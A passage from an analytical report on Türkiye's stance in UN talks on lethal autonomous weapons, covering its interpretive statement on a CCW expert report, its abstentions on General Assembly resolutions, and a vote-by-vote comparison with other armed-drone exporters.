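If every "must" restates an existing duty and "control" adds nothing to existing law, it is hard to name anything the report would require Türkiye to do differently. Switzerland had wanted the text to preserve existing obligations "without weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". Türkiye qualifies the text in a separate statement. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" might undermine the law, though it did not name Türkiye.

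Türkiye's understandings reduce the report's value as evidence. If all 128 parties had accepted the wording without qualification, lawyers could have cited it more confidently as a shared view of what the law already requires. The report would not have bound any state in either case because, as France had reminded delegations, it was not a treaty.

There is a good defence of Türkiye's interpretive statement. Under consensus, a reluctant state can insist on removing a paragraph for everyone, which is roughly what happened to the paragraph containing "shall". An interpretive statement leaves the text in place, and the other 127 parties can still read it differently. Supporters of stronger rules are generally better off if a state records its doubts than if it has another paragraph deleted.

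This reply is weaker because Türkiye also relied on the qualifiers in the report's recommendations, which it called "essential for us to join consensus". The chair later summarised the first recommendation as asking the review conference to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Türkiye therefore had protective wording in the report as well as its own interpretation on the record. It did not say whether it would have blocked the report without the qualifiers.

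A treaty could resolve most of the legal points because its obligations would bind every state that joined, including those outside Additional Protocol I. The understanding about mission parameters would be harder to settle, because negotiators would have to decide whether it is enough for a person to approve a type of target and a search area, or whether someone must also choose the particular vehicle.

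## Türkiye's General Assembly votes beside those of other drone exporters

Türkiye abstained in all five of its known votes on the General Assembly's autonomous weapons resolutions, two in the First Committee and three in plenary. China and Iran also abstained all five times. The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third, Israel went from abstaining to voting no, and the United Arab Emirates went from abstaining to voting yes. All six countries make armed drones and supply them to others, so an interest in exports evidently doesn't lead countries to vote the same way.

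### The resolutions and the votes

The Assembly asked for the Secretary-General's report in 2023 and set up the New York consultations in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) described the consultations as a new forum under UN auspices. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported that 96 states attended them.

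The 2025 resolution provided for no more consultations of this kind. It only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and called on the CCW parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". This moved the General Assembly closer to Türkiye's preferred forum, the CCW, but also to the treaty Türkiye opposes.

| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | Türkiye | United States | Israel | China | Iran | UAE |
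| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| Plenary, 22 December 2023 (78/241) | 152–4–11 | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161–3–13 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Plenary, 2 December 2024 (79/62) | 166–3–15 | Abstain | Yes | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Yes |
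| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156–5–8 | Abstain | No | No | Abstain | Abstain | Yes |
| Plenary, 1 December 2025 (80/57) | 164–6–7 | Abstain | No | No | Abstain | Abstain | Yes or absent |
| First Committee, 2026 | 163 yes, rest unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Plenary, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

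The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) and *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) list individual states' committee votes. For the 2024 committee vote, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives only the totals. The United Nations press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the states that voted no or abstained in the 2025 plenary votes. The Emirates are on neither list, so they either voted yes or were absent.

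The only known result for 2026 is the 163 yes votes reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Türkiye's vote, the resolution's content and whether the plenary has voted on it are unconfirmed.

The resolution received fewer yes votes in plenary than in committee in 2023, mostly because fewer states voted. The UN General Assembly roll call lists 26 states that did not vote, ten more than in committee. Madagascar and South Sudan went from yes to abstention, and Niger went from no to abstention. None of the six exporters changed its vote between the two stages.

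### What Türkiye objected to

The First Committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2023 resolution and on another eleven in 2025. Türkiye abstained all 22 times.

The content of the paragraphs does not explain all of these abstentions. In 2025, Türkiye abstained on a paragraph that recognised the contributions of the ICRC, industry and others to the discussion. It also abstained on a paragraph stating that international law, including IHL, applies to autonomous weapons, although in 2019 it had let the GGE adopt guiding principles affirming that IHL applies to them. The second paragraph also mentions human rights law, and Iran had objected in 2023 to bringing human rights into the resolution. Türkiye may share that objection, but it is not known to have said so.

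Türkiye abstained on all eleven paragraphs put to separate votes in 2025, and only China, Iran and Saudi Arabia did the same. This suggests that the Turkish delegation had instructions about the resolution as a whole. Türkiye might have found it easy to support the paragraph about the role of humans in the use of force, but nobody requested a separate vote on it.

In 2025 Poland also abstained on the whole resolution, but it voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs, including the one about future negotiations in the CCW. It abstained on the paragraphs that recalled the Assembly's earlier resolutions, noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, welcomed the New York consultations and put the subject on the next year's agenda. Poland seems to have objected mainly to the Assembly's involvement. It had said in 2023 that the CCW was the most appropriate forum and that other forums often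 lacked technical and diplomatic capacity.

India did roughly the reverse, abstaining on the paragraph about future negotiations and on two others but voting for the resolution. Japan and South Korea also abstained on the negotiations paragraph and voted for the resolution. Türkiye could have recorded its opposition to a treaty in the same way and still voted yes on the resolution.

Türkiye's preference for the CCW does not fully explain its abstentions either. In 2023 the United States, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea all said the CCW was the best forum but voted yes. Several of them hoped the Secretary-General's report would help the GGE. China, however, cited its preference for the CCW as one of its reasons for abstaining.

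Opposition to a treaty would explain Türkiye's abstention in 2025 better than its abstention in 2023, when the main request was for a report. Türkiye may have seen even the report as a first step towards negotiations in New York. Russia voiced a similar suspicion when it told the committee that the draft showed a clear intention to move the subject from the CCW to the United Nations.

A search found no Turkish explanation of vote on any of these resolutions, though Türkiye may have given one. The plenary voted separately on 19 provisions in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Türkiye's votes on those provisions might also help clarify its position, but they are unconfirmed.

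### The resolution on military AI

On 6 November 2025, the day it abstained on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, Türkiye voted for a resolution on AI in the military domain that it co-sponsored. The result was 163 in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. Türkiye supported at least six of the fourteen paragraphs that were voted on separately. The plenary adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Türkiye neither opposed it nor abstained.

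In that resolution the Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva about the Secretary-General's report on military AI. According to the United Nations press release, they would cover "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps". Türkiye was therefore willing to have the Assembly organise talks outside the CCW on military AI, and even on possible rules for it. It objects to something more specific about the autonomous weapons resolutions.

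The two texts overlap. One paragraph of the autonomous weapons resolution stresses the importance of addressing military AI multilaterally and takes note of the Assembly's previous resolution on the subject. Türkiye voted for the military AI text, then abstained on that paragraph at the committee's next meeting.

The difference may be that the military AI resolution creates no path to a treaty on a particular kind of weapon. The resolution also fits Türkiye's participation in REAIM, since its main sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, are also REAIM's host countries. Neither explanation comes from Türkiye itself.

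The other exporters split differently on the military AI resolution. China voted for it, and the Emirates do not appear in the committee's list of votes on it. Iran abstained on both this resolution and the one on autonomous weapons, and the United States and Israel voted against both.

### The United States and Israel

The United States had reservations even when it voted yes. In 2023 it told the First Committee that it did not support "the creation of a parallel process" to the CCW and that the time was not right to negotiate a binding treaty. It and six other governments had proposed draft articles to clarify how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and it called these articles the best way to make progress. It still voted for the 2024 resolution, which set up consultations outside the CCW.

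In 2025 the United States voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs and against four. It supported the paragraphs on the application of international law and the risk of an arms race. The four it opposed covered the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, the New York consultations, future negotiations and the next year's agenda. These votes match the objections it made in 2023, but it still supported the resolution that year and was no longer willing to in 2025.

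Some of the change probably has little to do with autonomous weapons. At the same session, the United States cast the only vote against the resolution on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the only vote against the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which 168 states supported. If the US government had become more hostile to UN disarmament texts in general, it could have changed its vote on autonomous weapons without changing its view of the weapons.

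Israel abstained on every paragraph in 2023. In 2025 it voted against the paragraph on the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty and the one on future negotiations, supported the one recalling earlier resolutions, and abstained on the other eight. This suggests that Israel moved from abstaining to opposing because of the prospect of negotiations, but that reason is inferred, since a search found no explanation of vote from Israel or Türkiye.

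### China, Iran and the Emirates

China voted the same way as Türkiye in 2025, but it accepts the idea of a treaty, which Türkiye rejects. In 2023 China told the committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument to prohibit fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", after states had agreed on matters such as the definition. This condition could delay negotiations for a long time, especially if China insists on a narrow definition.

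China gave two reasons for abstaining in 2023. It thought new discussions in the Assembly would harm the work in the CCW, and it complained that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with the broader category of autonomous weapons systems. Its explanation covered only that year's text. The 2025 resolution gave the CCW more prominence, which might have eased the first concern, but its operative paragraphs still referred to "autonomous weapons systems" without the word "lethal".

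Iran also complained in 2023 that the draft lacked a clear definition. It objected to the reference to human rights and to a paragraph that mentioned an event from which some member states had been excluded. It also wanted the GGE to concentrate on the members of the CCW. Iran did not say in that explanation whether it wanted a treaty.

The Emirates abstained in both 2023 votes on the whole resolution, but in committee they voted for all four operative paragraphs, including the request for the Secretary-General's report, and for four of the seven preambular paragraphs that went to separate votes. In December 2024 they voted for the whole text, according to the UN General Assembly roll call. In 2025 they supported all eleven paragraphs, including the one on future negotiations.

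This makes the Emirates the clearest contrast with Türkiye among the six. Their reason for changing their position is not known. Their vote for the 2025 resolution did not commit them to a treaty, because the Assembly only "noted" the Secretary-General's calls for one and left the kind of instrument open.

### Whether exports explain the votes

Türkiye sells the Bayraktar TB2 and other armed drones. The United States sells the Reaper, Israel the Harop loitering munition, and China the Wing Loong. Iran has supplied Shahed attack drones to Russia, and the Emirati state-owned group EDGE makes armed drones and loitering munitions for export.

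A good test would compare each country's votes with the value or number of the drones it exports. No recent figures from governments or from SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks arms transfers, have been confirmed for Türkiye or the other five countries. Without them, only a cruder comparison is possible, between the votes of countries that export armed drones and the votes of those that don't.

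Only 13 states voted no or abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in the First Committee in 2025, and five of the six exporters compared here were among them. But these six are a selection of well-known exporters, and a fuller list would include more yes votes. Germany, for example, supported the resolution, although the German company Helsing makes AI-guided strike drones for Ukraine.

Drone exports also poorly explain why countries change their votes. The United States was a major exporter both when it voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and when it voted no in 2025. The United Arab Emirates started voting yes while still exporting drones. Exports might still make a government more cautious, but something else must have determined when these two countries changed their votes.

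Several states that withheld support have little drone industry to protect. Burundi abstained in committee in 2025 and then voted no in plenary. Nicaragua abstained both times, and Fiji abstained in the 2024 plenary. Poland sells some loitering munitions abroad but is a much smaller exporter than Türkiye. Its votes on the separate paragraphs suggest that it was concerned about the forum.

The 2024 abstentions suggest another possible motive. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained in plenary that year, as did Ukraine, which was fighting a war in which both sides depended on drones. These governments may have worried about restricting weapons their own armies would need. The roll call does not record their reasons, and if they had this worry, it did not always prevent support, since the three Baltic states and Romania voted yes in committee a year later.

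Military need could explain Türkiye's abstentions just as well. Its forces use armed drones extensively. In 2023 Türkiye also abstained on the resolution about the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which it has not joined, but on the same day it voted for the resolution on the mine ban treaty, which it has joined. Türkiye therefore seems reluctant to endorse restrictions it has not already accepted.

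The commercial argument also depends on which drones the rules would cover. The TB2 is remotely piloted, so many of Türkiye's past sales would probably fall outside a treaty on LAWS. A treaty would matter more commercially for future products, and for current ones such as the KARGU if they can find and attack targets by themselves. Total drone exports would therefore overstate how much of the business was at risk.

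Abstaining does little to protect Türkiye's drone exports, because the resolutions are not binding and each passed by too wide a margin for Türkiye's vote to have changed the result. If exports did influence the vote, Türkiye was presumably trying to avoid endorsing a process that might later lead to restrictions or stigma. Voting no would have distanced it from that process more clearly, but might have been awkward for a government that says it supports human control.

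In 2025 Türkiye voted for a UN resolution on transparency in armaments, even though such texts might bring scrutiny to the arms trade. Iran and the Emirates abstained. Türkiye's vote is only weak evidence against the export explanation, because a government can accept reporting on its sales and still oppose restrictions on what it sells.

The closest thing to a documented commercial motive is Türkiye's request in September 2026 that the GGE's report not interfere with legitimate industrial activities. The request shows that the government was considering industry, but it came nine months after Türkiye's last known vote and concerned a different document. No known Turkish statement connects the abstentions to exports. Even a statement that mentioned industry might not establish a commercial motive, because the companies that export Turkish drones also supply Türkiye's own armed forces.
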